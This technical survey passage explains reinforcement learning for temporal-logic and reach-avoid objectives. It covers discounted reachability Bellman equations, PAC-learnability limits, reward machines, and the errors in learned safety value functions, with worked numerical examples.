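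Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is not limited to one reward scheme. They considered translations from formulas to rewards that guarantee, whatever the transition probabilities are, that every policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. With discounted rewards, no such translation exists even for "eventually b" or "always b", even if the rewards can depend on the entire history. The proof uses a case where one policy is certain to reach the goal but takes so long that a faster, riskier policy earns more.

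Averaging the reward over infinite time removes the bias against slow policies. Giving a reward of 1 at every step after b first holds then translates "eventually b" exactly. For "b infinitely often", however, no single reward machine works in every environment, because a run can satisfy this formula while b becomes so rare that the average reward is barely higher than if b never held.

Another way to remove the bias is to set γ to exactly 1 and discount only in accepting states. The safe route then has value 1 and the shortcut 0.95. Several later methods allow this, including the 2023 version by the LCRL researchers. Xuan and colleagues showed that the Bellman equation then has multiple solutions again. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the robot can never leave either state. The first state has value 1, but for the second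 the equation reduces to V = V, which any value satisfies. If the learner happens to assign the second state a value of 2, it picks the wrong action.

They proved that, for a fixed policy on finitely many states, the Bellman equation has the true value as its only solution exactly when γ is below 1, or when γ = 1 and the solution is 0 throughout every rejecting trap. A rejecting trap is a group of states that the robot keeps moving among forever without reaching an accepting one. Some traps, like "failed" in the example, are visible in the automaton, but others depend on the environment. If the robot visits A and then falls into a pit, the automaton stays in "A done", and nothing in the formula shows that B is now out of reach. A table of values that starts at 0 stays at 0 in such a trap, but a neural network may assign the pit a positive value because it resembles states from which B is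 reachable.

### What finite experience cannot settle

For "always g", even a tiny error in an estimated probability can matter. Littman and colleagues consider a robot that chooses between two actions and then repeats its choice forever. If the action keeps the robot in the good state with probability exactly 1 each time, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1, but if that probability is 0.9999, the robot eventually leaves that state and satisfies the formula with probability 0. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish the two cases.

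Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined exactly which formulas have this difficulty. They used a standard criterion called PAC (probably approximately correct), which requires the learner to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the guarantee must hold in every environment. They proved that an LTL formula meets this criterion if and only if it is finitary, meaning that whether it holds can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe" are not.

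The proof uses two environments that differ only in what two actions do. In one, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. Until the robot leaves its starting place, the learner can only guess which environment it is in, so it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples when p = 0.1, about 1,600 when p = 0.001, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no sample size works for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

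Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, even if the number of samples is allowed to grow faster than polynomially. Both results depend on unknown probabilities that may be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so they do not apply to a deterministic system with finitely many states, where trying each action once in each state reveals every transition. Yang and colleagues point out that a guarantee is also possible if the learner knows the smallest transition probability in advance.

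Another way around the result is to change the logic. The geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) of Littman and colleagues gives each temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at every step, so "always g" means that g must hold until a random deadline. Suppose the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step and, if it doesn't, the robot slips and violates g with probability s. The robot then satisfies the formula with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9s), which is 1 for s = 0 and 0.991 for s = 0.001. Under ordinary LTL, the probabilities are 1 and 0. However, the GLTL formula covers only about ten steps on average, so the policy may ignore dangers further ahead.

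Reward schemes based on Büchi automata involve a similar compromise, but it is less explicit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls the objectives of these schemes "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the formula only for parameter values that no actual run can use.

### Learning faster from a known machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) builds on the fact that the learner knows the automaton, even if it does not know the environment. A reward machine, an idea from 2018, is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards as it moves between states. Programmers usually let the learner see only the reward values, but with a reward machine it can also see the rules that produce them.

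One benefit is that the learner can use a single step of experience to update its values for several automaton states. If the robot enters A when the automaton is in "nothing yet", the learner can work out from the table that the same step would have led from "B done" to "both done", and update its value for "B done" as well. Toro Icarte and Klassen also use the reward machine to split a task into parts and to add intermediate rewards automatically. They report faster learning and better policies in tabular and continuous environments. Reward machines can express loops, sequences and conditions, and later variants extend them. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, adds a stack, a form of memory with no fixed limit.

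The automaton can also guide exploration. In the running example, the robot gets no reward until it has visited both regions, and if it moves randomly, it may take a very long time to do this even once. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, count how many transitions separate each automaton state from acceptance. The count is two from "nothing yet" and one from "A done". When their learner explores, it sometimes picks a random action and sometimes the action most likely to reduce this count, according to a rough model of the environment that it builds as it learns. The rewards stay the same, so any guarantee that comes with them still holds. In their experiments, the learner needed fewer samples than methods with random exploration, and its advantage grew with the size of the product.

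All these methods train a policy for one formula. *DeepLTL* (2024) trains a single policy that can follow formulas it was not trained on, including ones about infinite behaviour. It uses the Büchi automaton to find a sequence of conditions that leads to acceptance, and gives this sequence to the policy as input. The test formulas include chains such as "p₁, then p₂, then p₃" and tasks that the robot must repeat forever.

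*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which breaks the automaton's paths into reach-avoid subgoals and gives the policy only the current subgoal and the observations relevant to it. Each subgoal is to reach the condition for the next transition while avoiding conditions that lead to failure. If a subgoal turns out to be impossible, the method searches for another path. GenZ-LTL substantially outperformed earlier methods on unseen formulas.

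A robot that solves subgoals separately may complete one in a place from which it cannot reach the next. The backward method of Chen, Li and Yin avoids this problem for targets in a fixed order. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address it with planning. They divide a building into rooms and, for each door, train a reach-avoid policy to leave through it without touching an obstacle. A planner then uses the policies' estimated success rates to choose the doors. In a grid world with moving adversaries, the combined controller reached the target with high probability, while a standard deep learner trained on the whole task failed to find a way there even with extra intermediate rewards.

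### The robustness score as a reward

An automaton only accepts or rejects a trajectory. Other researchers used the robustness score as the reward, which also measures how strongly the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues combined this score with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for problems with discrete states and formulas with a fixed time horizon. Because the score depends on several moments, they added recent history to the state. Li and colleagues point out that this does not scale well to large or continuous systems.

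Q-learning also needs a sum over time, while the score of "eventually r" is a maximum. Both groups approximate the maximum with a formula called log-sum-exp:

max(r₁, …, rₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(exp(βr₁) + … + exp(βrₙ))

For large β, the biggest term dominates the sum. Since the logarithm is increasing, ranking trajectories by the right-hand side is the same as ranking them by the sum of exp(βr) over time, which a learner can collect step by step. A similar formula with the signs reversed approximates a minimum. For a single maximum, the approximation is never below the true value and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β.

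This error can make a failed trajectory score as a success. A robot that hovers just outside the goal with r = −0.4 for 100 steps never reaches it, but with β = 10 its approximate score is +0.06. The error can also rank trajectories incorrectly. Suppose one trajectory has r = 1 at a single step and −1 at the other 99, while another has r = 0.5 at all 100 steps. The first has the higher maximum, but with β = 1 its sum is 39 and the other's is 165. Smoothing can therefore change which trajectory is best for some values of β, although Li and colleagues list among their results that it does not. With β = 10, the ranking is correct, but the reward for a step at r = 1 is then about 150 times the reward for a step at r = 0.5, and rewards that vary this much make learning unstable.

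Li and colleagues score whole trajectories instead of rewarding each step. The exact score has kinks where it has no gradient, so they smooth it. Their algorithm tries out a batch of trajectories and uses the gradient of the smoothed score to compute a slightly better version of each. It then shifts the policy towards the original trajectories that most resemble the improved versions.

When outcomes are random, the average score can also favour the wrong policy. A policy that scores 10 half the time and −1 otherwise averages 4.5, so it ranks above one that always scores 1, even though it violates the specification half the time. The exponential sum exaggerates this preference because rare high scores dominate the sum. The automaton methods avoid this problem because their objective is the probability of success. In a deterministic system, the reach equation V = max{r, V+} gives the exact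 maximum without smoothing, but its update is not a contraction.

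## Discounted equations that a learner can solve

The avoid, reach and reach-avoid updates never widen the gap between two guesses at the value function, but they may not shrink it, so a learner that starts from a wrong guess can stay wrong forever. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the discount factor solves this problem by scaling down all future rewards. In an equation made of minima and maxima, the discount can go in several places. Each placement gives a contraction and changes the solution in a different way.

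### Shifting the score before discounting it

Akametalu and colleagues considered and rejected the obvious way to discount "always q", which is to multiply the safety score at step t by γᵗ and then take the minimum. A discount should make distant moments matter less, which in a minimum means raising their scores, but multiplying a positive score by γᵗ lowers it. A robot that keeps a clearance of 1 forever would score 0, because its discounted clearance shrinks toward 0 over time.

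Their solution uses the bound L on the size of the safety score. Once they subtract L, every score is zero or negative, so multiplying by γᵗ can only raise it. They discount the shifted scores, take the minimum and add L back. Step t then contributes

L − γᵗ·(L − q(xₜ))

which starts at q and rises towards L as the moment moves further into the future. They call this the minimum discounted reward, and its Bellman equation is

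V = min{ q, (1 − γ)L + γV+ }

Here γ multiplies V+, so the update is a contraction and its limit no longer depends on the starting guess. Akametalu and colleagues checked this on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must keep its position and speed within fixed limits. Starting from 0 everywhere, the iteration ended within 0.0003 of the solution computed from the usual starting guess. An engineer can therefore start from the solution for a similar vehicle, or solve the problem on a coarse grid and use the result as the starting guess on a fine one.

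A contraction also lets us bound the error of a guess without knowing the answer. The error is at most the largest change that one update makes to the guess, divided by 1 − γ. Akametalu and colleagues suggest using this bound to choose between two starting guesses. The bound becomes looser as γ approaches 1. If an update changes no value by more than 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9999 the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful when scores lie between −1 and 1.

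Akametalu and colleagues also gave a version of the update for a learner that has only sampled transitions and an approximate value function, but left it for future work.

### Anchoring the value to the present

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, turned to learning with a different discount. Their safety equation is

V = (1 − γ)·q + γ·min{q, V+}

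It mixes the avoid equation with the current state's safety score, whereas the minimum discounted reward uses the constant L. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits this form to recorded data from extreme driving, with a safety score that covers both collisions and loss of stability.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to "q until r". Their discounted reach-avoid equation is

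V = (1 − γ)·min{r, q} + γ·min{q, max{r, V+}}

The proof that this is a contraction takes four steps. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d at every state.

1. V+ and W+ also differ by at most d, as in the ordinary Bellman equation.
2. Taking the maximum with the same r, and then the minimum with the same q, cannot widen the gap between two numbers.
3. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γd.
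4. The term (1 − γ)·min{r, q} is the same for both guesses, so it adds nothing to the gap.

The update therefore has exactly one fixed point. Hsu and colleagues use this in the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. With finitely many states and actions, the learner converges to this fixed point with probability 1 if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate.

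The discounted equation's unique solution is also the desired one. In cell 7 of the earlier example, where the robot stands still with r = −3 and q = 1, every number from −3 to 1 solves the undiscounted equation. For V in that range, the discounted equation becomes V = (1 − γ)·(−3) + γV, and its only solution is V = −3, the true value. The −3 in this equation is the term min{r, q}, which is also the function from which the undiscounted iteration has to start. Discounting puts this starting guess into the equation, so every update includes it. Similarly, the safety equation of Fisac and colleagues contains q, the correct starting guess for the avoid update.

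Hsu and colleagues read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the present step. If it ends, the score is the current min{r, q}. If it continues, the usual reach-avoid equation applies. This reading helps explain the equation, but the value is not exactly the average score of an episode that ends at random. Suppose that r is 0 now, −1 at the next step and 1 from then on, that q is always 1, and that γ = 0.5. The episode lasts long enough to reach r = 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise scores 0, so the average score is 0.25. The equation gives 1 for the third state and 0 for the first two. The results differ because the equation averages over the future before it takes the maximum with r.

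*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that Fisac and colleagues insert the discount ad hoc. The main justification for both equations is their behavior as γ tends to 1. Hsu and colleagues prove that the solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation converges to the true reach-avoid value in this limit. For any γ below 1, however, the two can differ, even in sign.

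### How discounting moves the boundary

Take a long chain of states that leads to a goal, with r = 1 at the goal, r = −1 elsewhere and q = 1 everywhere. The robot can walk to the goal from any state, so the true reach-avoid value is 1 throughout. In the discounted equation the goal also has value 1. One step away, the value is (1 − γ)·(−1) + γ·1 = 2γ − 1. Every further step multiplies V + 1 by γ, so the value k steps from the goal is

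V = 2γᵏ − 1

For γ = 0.99, this value is 0.01 at 68 steps and slightly below 0 at 69, so beyond 68 steps its sign wrongly indicates that the goal is out of reach. A controller that acts 20 times per second takes 68 steps in 3.4 seconds.

The limit theorem still holds, because for each fixed k, 2γᵏ − 1 tends to 1 as γ tends to 1. But no single γ below 1 gives the right sign at every distance. At 1,000 steps, γ has to exceed 0.9993.

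The horizon also depends on how the designer scores the states. Suppose r is 1 at the goal and −k at k steps from it. The states on the way then lower the value much more, and with γ = 0.99 the value turns negative beyond 13 steps from the goal. Clipping large distances lengthens the horizon without changing which states can reach the goal.

These errors can only lower the value, because the term min{r, q} that discounting mixes in is never larger than min{q, max{r, V+}}. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with a value of at least 0 always lies inside the true reach-avoid set. This set grows as γ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ tends to 1. With the exact solution, a robot might therefore decline a task it could have completed, but it would never start one it cannot complete. A neural network that only approximates the solution can make both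 kinds of error, as experiments by Hsu and colleagues show.

For the avoid problem, the same kind of discount errs in the dangerous direction. Take a chain on which q = 1 until the robot crashes, with q = −1, after k unavoidable steps. The true avoid value is −1. The equation of Fisac and colleagues gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

which is positive beyond 68 steps for γ = 0.99, so a state from which the robot is certain to crash counts as safe. In general, q is never smaller than min{q, V+}, so mixing it in can only raise the value. The minimum discounted reward with L = 1 gives the same numbers on this chain. The two differ when the robot has less clearance on the way. If q is 0.2 before the crash, the minimum discounted reward still misses the crash beyond 68 steps, because it pulls the value towards L = 1. The equation of Fisac and colleagues pulls it only towards 0.2 and misses the crash beyond 178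 steps.

Akametalu and colleagues state the direction of this error and offer a correction. The states with Z ≤ 0, where Z is their discounted value, are all truly unsafe, but they may not be all the unsafe states. Suppose an engineer knows that the worst moment always comes within T steps. Then every unsafe state has

Z ≤ L·(1 − γᵀ)

and treating all states below this threshold as unsafe misses none of them. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the threshold is 0.634. A robot that will crash with q = −1 after exactly 100 steps has Z = 0.268, so the corrected test catches it, whereas the test Z ≤ 0 does not. The correction also rejects some safe states, including any whose present safety score q is below 0.634, because Z is never higher than q. In their test on the moving point, the two thresholds enclosed the true boundary from both sides, and the gap between them narrowed as the discount became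 weaker. The method depends on knowing T, which is hard to establish for a system that an engineer cannot solve exactly.

### Raising the discount factor during training

Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion but slows learning. On the chain, the value k steps away changes sign when γᵏ falls below 1/2, which is also when the contraction guarantees that k updates halve the initial error. With a discount factor that gives the right sign up to 1,000 steps away, halving the error of a bad starting guess may therefore take about 1,000 sweeps.

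Hsu and colleagues compromise by raising γ during training. In several of their experiments, γ starts at 0.8, and the gap between γ and 1 halves after every twentieth of the training until γ reaches 0.999999. On the chain, this would extend the horizon from 3 steps to about 693,000. The learner first finds the states near the goal and then extends the set outwards, using each solution as the starting guess for the next. This works because repeatedly applying a contraction converges from any starting guess.

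The effect appears in a test problem where a point moves upwards at a constant speed and has to steer between obstacles into a target box. When the values are stored in a table over a grid of 81 by 241 cells, the computed reach-avoid set covers little more than the target at low γ. As γ rises, the set grows towards the true set without crossing its boundary. A neural network shows the same pattern, with some errors near the boundary.

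Hsu and colleagues report that starting γ as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and left the network with a poor value function. They did not always start lower, though. They trained the same moving point with γ fixed at 0.9999 when they compared their method with a sum of rewards.

### Discounting that keeps the sign

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, criticise earlier discounted methods for producing reach-avoid sets that are too small in practice. Their alternative returns to the option that Akametalu and colleagues rejected, which is to multiply the scores by a decaying weight without shifting them first. Because γᵗ is positive, every score keeps its sign. A maximum is positive exactly when one of its terms is, so the discounted score for "eventually r" is positive exactly when r is positive at some moment.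 In discrete time, the three equations become

reach: V = max{r, γV+}

avoid: V = min{q, γV+}

reach-avoid: V = min{q, max{r, γV+}}

They are contractions for the same reason as before. The minimum discounted reward solves the same avoid equation with q − L in place of q, so the two methods differ only in the shift by L, which moves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

The table compares the two kinds of discounting on the chain that leads to the goal, for γ = 0.99. The last row is for a state from which the robot can stay safe but never reach the goal.

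| Steps to the goal | True value | Equation of Hsu and colleagues | Sign-preserving equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.904 |
| 68 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 69 | 1 | −0.0003 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 1 | −0.732 | 0.134 |
| 500 | 1 | −0.987 | 0.007 |
| goal out of reach | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Li, Gong and Herbert work in continuous time and include an opponent who tries to make the robot fail. They prove that, for every positive discount rate, the states with a strictly positive value are exactly those from which the robot can reach the goal safely in finite time, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that the update is a contraction and that the value is the unique viscosity solution of the corresponding continuous equation.

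A higher discount rate can help by limiting how steeply the value changes between nearby states. Trajectories that start close together can drift apart exponentially, so a value that depends on distant moments may be very steep. Li, Gong and Herbert show that the steepness stays bounded if the scores decay faster than the trajectories can separate. They solve the continuous equation numerically on a grid for a car with three state variables. The contraction would allow a learner to find the same value, but they do not test this.

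The same paper also treats a harder task, in which the robot must reach the target, settle there and stay safe throughout. A reach-avoid value ignores what happens after arrival, so Li, Gong and Herbert combine it with a second function. This function multiplies the distance from the desired resting place by an exponentially growing weight and takes the largest result over all time. Its value is finite only if the distance shrinks at least as fast as the weight grows. If the distance halves at every step, the value is finite when the weight grows by half per step but infinite when the weight triples. A finite value guarantees that the robot settles at least as fast as the rate chosen for the weight.

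### The operator of El-Hajj and colleagues and its tests

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the sign-preserving reach value and its connection to reinforcement learning. They credit the value to Choi and colleagues, who proposed a "control barrier-value function" for the avoid problem in 2021. According to El-Hajj and colleagues, that work kept the sign under exponential discounting and gave a continuous equation, but no Bellman update whose fixed point is the value. They also write that earlier research had achieved either a contraction or the correct sign, but never both in one Bellman equation. Li, Gong and Herbert's result has both, and it covers the reach problem as the special case where q is a constant at least as large as every value of r.

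Their update looks ahead over a short interval of length σ. Written with higher values as better, it is

V(x) = the best over all controls of max{ the highest e^(−λs)·r(x(s)) for s from 0 to σ, e^(−λσ)·V(x(σ)) }

where λ is the discount rate. The first term covers arrivals during the interval, and the second covers later ones. Checking the whole interval matters because a fast robot could enter the goal and leave it again between two updates. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore divide each interval into smaller time steps. They prove that the solution of this discretized update converges to the exact value as the time steps shrink and the set of available controls fills out. The choice of σ involves a compromise, because a short interval reduces some numerical errors but brings the factor e^(−λσ) closer to 1, which slows convergence.

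They tested the update on two small problems. In both, a neural network learned the value by fitting the right-hand side of the equation at randomly chosen states. The interval was 0.1 seconds with ten time steps, and the discount rate was 1 per second. These values give a discount factor of about 0.905 per update, although the paper prints 0.9512.

In the first problem, a point on a line has to reach a small region around a given position and speed. The learned value closely matched a reference solution computed on a grid. But this problem cannot test whether the boundary stays in place, since there is no boundary when the point can reach the goal from every state.

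In the second problem, a car that drives at a constant speed of 1 metre per second and can only steer has to avoid a circular region. If the car is too close to the region and heading towards it, it can no longer turn away in time. El-Hajj and colleagues computed the boundary of the states where this happens without a discount, using an established grid solver with a long time horizon, and compared it with the boundary from the learned value. The two boundaries aligned well, while the values differed in size, as expected. They judged the agreement from plots and give no error rate.

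These tests are stronger evidence for the equation than for learning from experience. The problems have two and three state variables, few enough to solve on a grid, and the algorithm uses a known model to simulate every available control from each sampled state. El-Hajj and colleagues classify the method as approximate dynamic programming and describe the version with unknown dynamics as an extension.

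### What it costs to keep the sign

With γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of only about 0.007. The sign is correct, but a learner has to estimate the value accurately enough to recover the sign. A network with errors of up to 0.01 can reliably get the sign right up to 458 steps from the goal, much further than the 67 steps within which the equation of Hsu and colleagues gives a value above 0.01. The horizon is still finite, and making the network ten times more accurate adds only 229 steps.

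With discounting, the size of the value is also no longer a safety margin. Suppose one path reaches the goal in 90 steps but passes a wall early on with a clearance of 0.45, while another takes 100 steps and always has a clearance of at least 1. With r = 1 at the goal, the undiscounted scores are 0.45 and 1, so the second path is better. The discounted scores are γ⁹⁰ = 0.405 and γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. Both paths satisfy the specification, but a robot that maximizes the discounted score takes the faster path over the one with more clearance.

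An unreachable goal creates a different problem. If r = −1 at every step, the discounted scores −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on climb towards 0, so the value over an infinite horizon is 0. The test for success therefore has to be V > 0, because V ≥ 0 would accept every state from which the robot can stay safe. El-Hajj and colleagues introduce their value with V ≥ 0 but prove their result for V > 0. Li, Gong and Herbert likewise require the goal and the safe region to exclude their boundaries. A robot that only touches the edge of the goal, where r = 0, scores the same as one that never arrives.

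In a system with finitely many states, the discounted reach-avoid value then sorts the states into three groups, apart from borderline cases in which r or q is exactly 0. It is positive where the robot can reach the goal safely, 0 where the robot cannot but can stay safe forever, and negative where a crash is unavoidable. The undiscounted value can be negative in both of the last two groups, so it does not separate them.

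For the avoid problem on its own, the same effect is a serious drawback. A clearance of 1 at every step gives the discounted scores 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, whose lower limit is 0. Every state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of 0, whether the robot passes obstacles at a metre or a centimetre. States from which a crash is unavoidable still have negative values, but a controller cannot use the value to choose between safe actions. The boundary is also sensitive to small errors, because a network estimate slightly below 0 wrongly marks a safe state as unsafe. This applies to the car in the second test, where the exact value is 0 throughout the safe region.

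The contraction proofs do not establish that a neural network will find the solution. They show that each exact update reduces the largest error over all states by the factor γ, but a network only approximates the update. It adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared error at the sampled states, and this can increase the error elsewhere by more than the update reduced it. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that the known bounds on this effect were derived for sums of rewards, and they leave the extension to minima and maxima as an open problem.

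## Why these values are hard to learn

Even when a discount gives each equation a single solution, a neural network that learns from a limited number of trajectories may fail to find it. One reason is that the scores can stay the same while a policy improves. Randomness in the system and the way maxima and minima affect errors also make learning harder.

### Scores that do not change

Suppose r is 1 in the goal and −1 everywhere else, and the robot has never entered the goal. Every trajectory so far scores −1, whether it passed close to the goal or led away from it. If the value estimates also start at −1, each update leaves them at −1, and all actions look equally good. The learner gets its first useful information when random exploration enters the goal.

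A score that falls with distance, such as minus the distance to the goal in metres, separates near misses from attempts that never come close, but it can mislead the learner. Suppose a robot stands at a wall with the goal one metre behind it, and the way round passes through places two, three and four metres from the goal. The true reach value is 0 at all of these places, because the robot can get to the goal from each of them. But a learner that has never completed the detour estimates that, from the place two metres away, turning back to the wall gives a best score of −1. It estimates −2 for going further out because, as far as it has seen, the robot then gets no closer to the goal than it already is. The learner therefore keeps sending the robot back to the wall until exploration carries it all the way round.

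Because these values depend on extremes, they can also fail to reflect progress. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) notes that if a policy becomes safer but its worst moment stays the same, the avoid value is unchanged at every state before that moment. A robot that hits three obstacles, with safety scores of −1, −2 and −5, does not raise this value by learning to miss the first two. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) derives a policy gradient for the reach value, which is the direction to change a policy's parameters to raise that value. A step passes credit to later actions only if the value after it is better than the present score, so actions taken after the best moment do not affect the gradient.

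Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a flat signal hinders learning by training the same algorithm with two Bellman equations. One gives a signal only on arrival at the goal, and the other uses a goal score that varies outside the goal. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal safely after the same number of training iterations.

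| Simulated task | Signal only on arrival | Varying goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (Safety HalfCheetah) | 44% | 80% |
| One-legged robot (Safety Hopper) | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot among hazards (PointGoal) | 45% | 78% |
| Aircraft (FixedWing) | 47% | 88% |

### Long sequences and luck

Suppose a robot has to complete five subgoals in order, and by exploring randomly it completes each one with probability 0.1 once the previous one is done. It then completes all five with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 attempts. After 100,000 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has never succeeded. If an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the robot needs about 100 million steps per success on average.

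The robustness score of a sequence is the lowest score among its subgoals, so it does not reward partial progress. With yes-or-no conditions, a trajectory that completes four of five subgoals scores −1, the same as one that completes none. Distance-like conditions help less than they do for a single goal. If the best scores for the five subgoals are 0, 0, −2, −3 and −7, the trajectory scores −7, and coming closer to the third or fourth subgoal does not change that score.

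If the learner could practise each subgoal from a state where the previous one is already complete, it would need about 10 attempts per subgoal, or 50 in total. Learning this way requires a separate value for each stage of the task.

### How errors spread

In the ordinary Bellman equation, an error in one state's value is multiplied by γᵏ by the time it reaches a state k steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, almost none of the error remains after 1,000 steps. The reach-avoid equation needs a γ much closer to 1 to get the sign of the value right at distant states, and with γ = 0.9999 about 90% of the error can remain after 1,000 steps.

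When V+ lies between r and q, V copies it almost exactly, including its error, but the error disappears when r or q determines V. Suppose the only way out of a large room is a narrow doorway with a true value of 0.05, and the network estimates −0.05. The error then spreads to every state in the room, and the learned values wrongly indicate that the robot cannot reach the goal from any of them.

Overestimates spread more easily than underestimates, because V+ is the highest value among the successors. If one successor's value is underestimated, the maximum can usually come from another. But suppose ten actions lead to ten states whose true values are all −0.1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 0.15, so the estimate of V+ averages about 0.05. A state from which the robot must fail then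 looks like one from which it can succeed.

Hsu and colleagues used a standard remedy, double deep Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one network and takes that action's value from another. The method of So and colleagues relies less on estimates. It applies the Bellman equation to several observed steps before using the network's estimate, and averages the results over different numbers of steps.

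### Errors near zero

If a network overestimates every value by 0.05, an ordinary reinforcement learner still chooses the same actions because their ranking doesn't change. But the sign of a reach-avoid value determines whether a state is predicted to succeed, so the same error turns every state with a true value between −0.05 and 0 into a predicted success. The boundary between predicted success and failure moves further where the value changes more slowly. An error of 0.05 moves it by half a metre if the value changes by 0.1 per metre, and by five metres if it changes by 0.01 per metre.

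Hsu and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with what happened when they ran the learned policies. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that can turn tightly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns widely | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
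| Attacking car against defending car | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

These errors come from the approximation, because the exact discounted solution would never produce a false success. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". They simulate the learned policy from a state and use the outcome in place of the network's value there. If the simulator is accurate, this method gives no false successes by construction, and its false-failure rates for the two single cars are 4.8% and 2.5%.

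In the game between two cars, a simulation tests the attacker against only one defender, the learned one. Hsu and colleagues also tested the attacker against 59,049 fixed sequences of defender actions. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one of these sequences kept it from winning, so the learned defender's weak play had made the attacker look better than it was.

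### Learning beyond the reach of a grid

Fisac and colleagues first checked Q-learning with their discounted safety equation against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than a grid can handle. By 2023, Ganai and colleagues were working with up to 76 observed quantities. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that these methods had scaled to camera data. It also warns that the methods need many samples and that their networks can forget what they learned earlier, which makes safety hard to guarantee when a robot has only a limited number of attempts.

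Work in 2026 extends the avoid value to more complicated machines. *λ-Reachability* builds on the discounted safety equation for humanoid robots. *CrossSafe* uses the avoid value in latent safety filters, which work on a compressed representation of what the robot observes, and aims to make these filters work across different robot bodies. Jiang and colleagues learned the avoid value from recorded extreme driving and tested the resulting controller on a real car on slippery ground.

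Researchers can train these value functions for systems much too large to solve on a grid, but they then have no grid solution to check the learned boundary against. Hsu and colleagues already had no reference solution for the lunar lander, which has only six state variables. For larger systems, the evidence is mostly how often the robot fails, which gives little information about rarely visited states near the boundary.

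### Constrained reinforcement learning as a rival

A learner can also handle safety without an avoid value. Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs, for example one unit per collision, below a threshold. A common method maximizes reward − λ·cost, raising the multiplier λ while the expected sum of costs is above the threshold and lowering it while the sum is below. Simpler versions use a fixed λ tuned by hand.

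Hsu and colleagues compared their method with a simple version of this, which minimizes a sum with −1 for the goal and a penalty for hazards. When the moving point had to steer between obstacles, minimizing the sum worked reasonably well with a penalty of 1, although the paths often passed close to obstacles. When there were two thin obstacles, the policy trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the central region, even when a collision ended the episode, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded almost everywhere. The comparison is not entirely even, because the first test used γ = 0.95 for the sum and γ = 0.9999 for the reach-avoid method, and a discount of 0.95 makes distant obstacles almost irrelevant.

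Ganai and colleagues object that the cost threshold needs a lot of tuning and usually permits some violations. If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, the constraint allows a policy to crash in one run out of ten. With the threshold at zero, a standard constrained method in their experiments caused few violations but earned almost no reward.

Their own method, RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization), combines the two approaches. It learns the probability φ(x) that the robot will ever violate a constraint after starting from x:

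φ(x) = max{violation(x), E[φ(x′)]}

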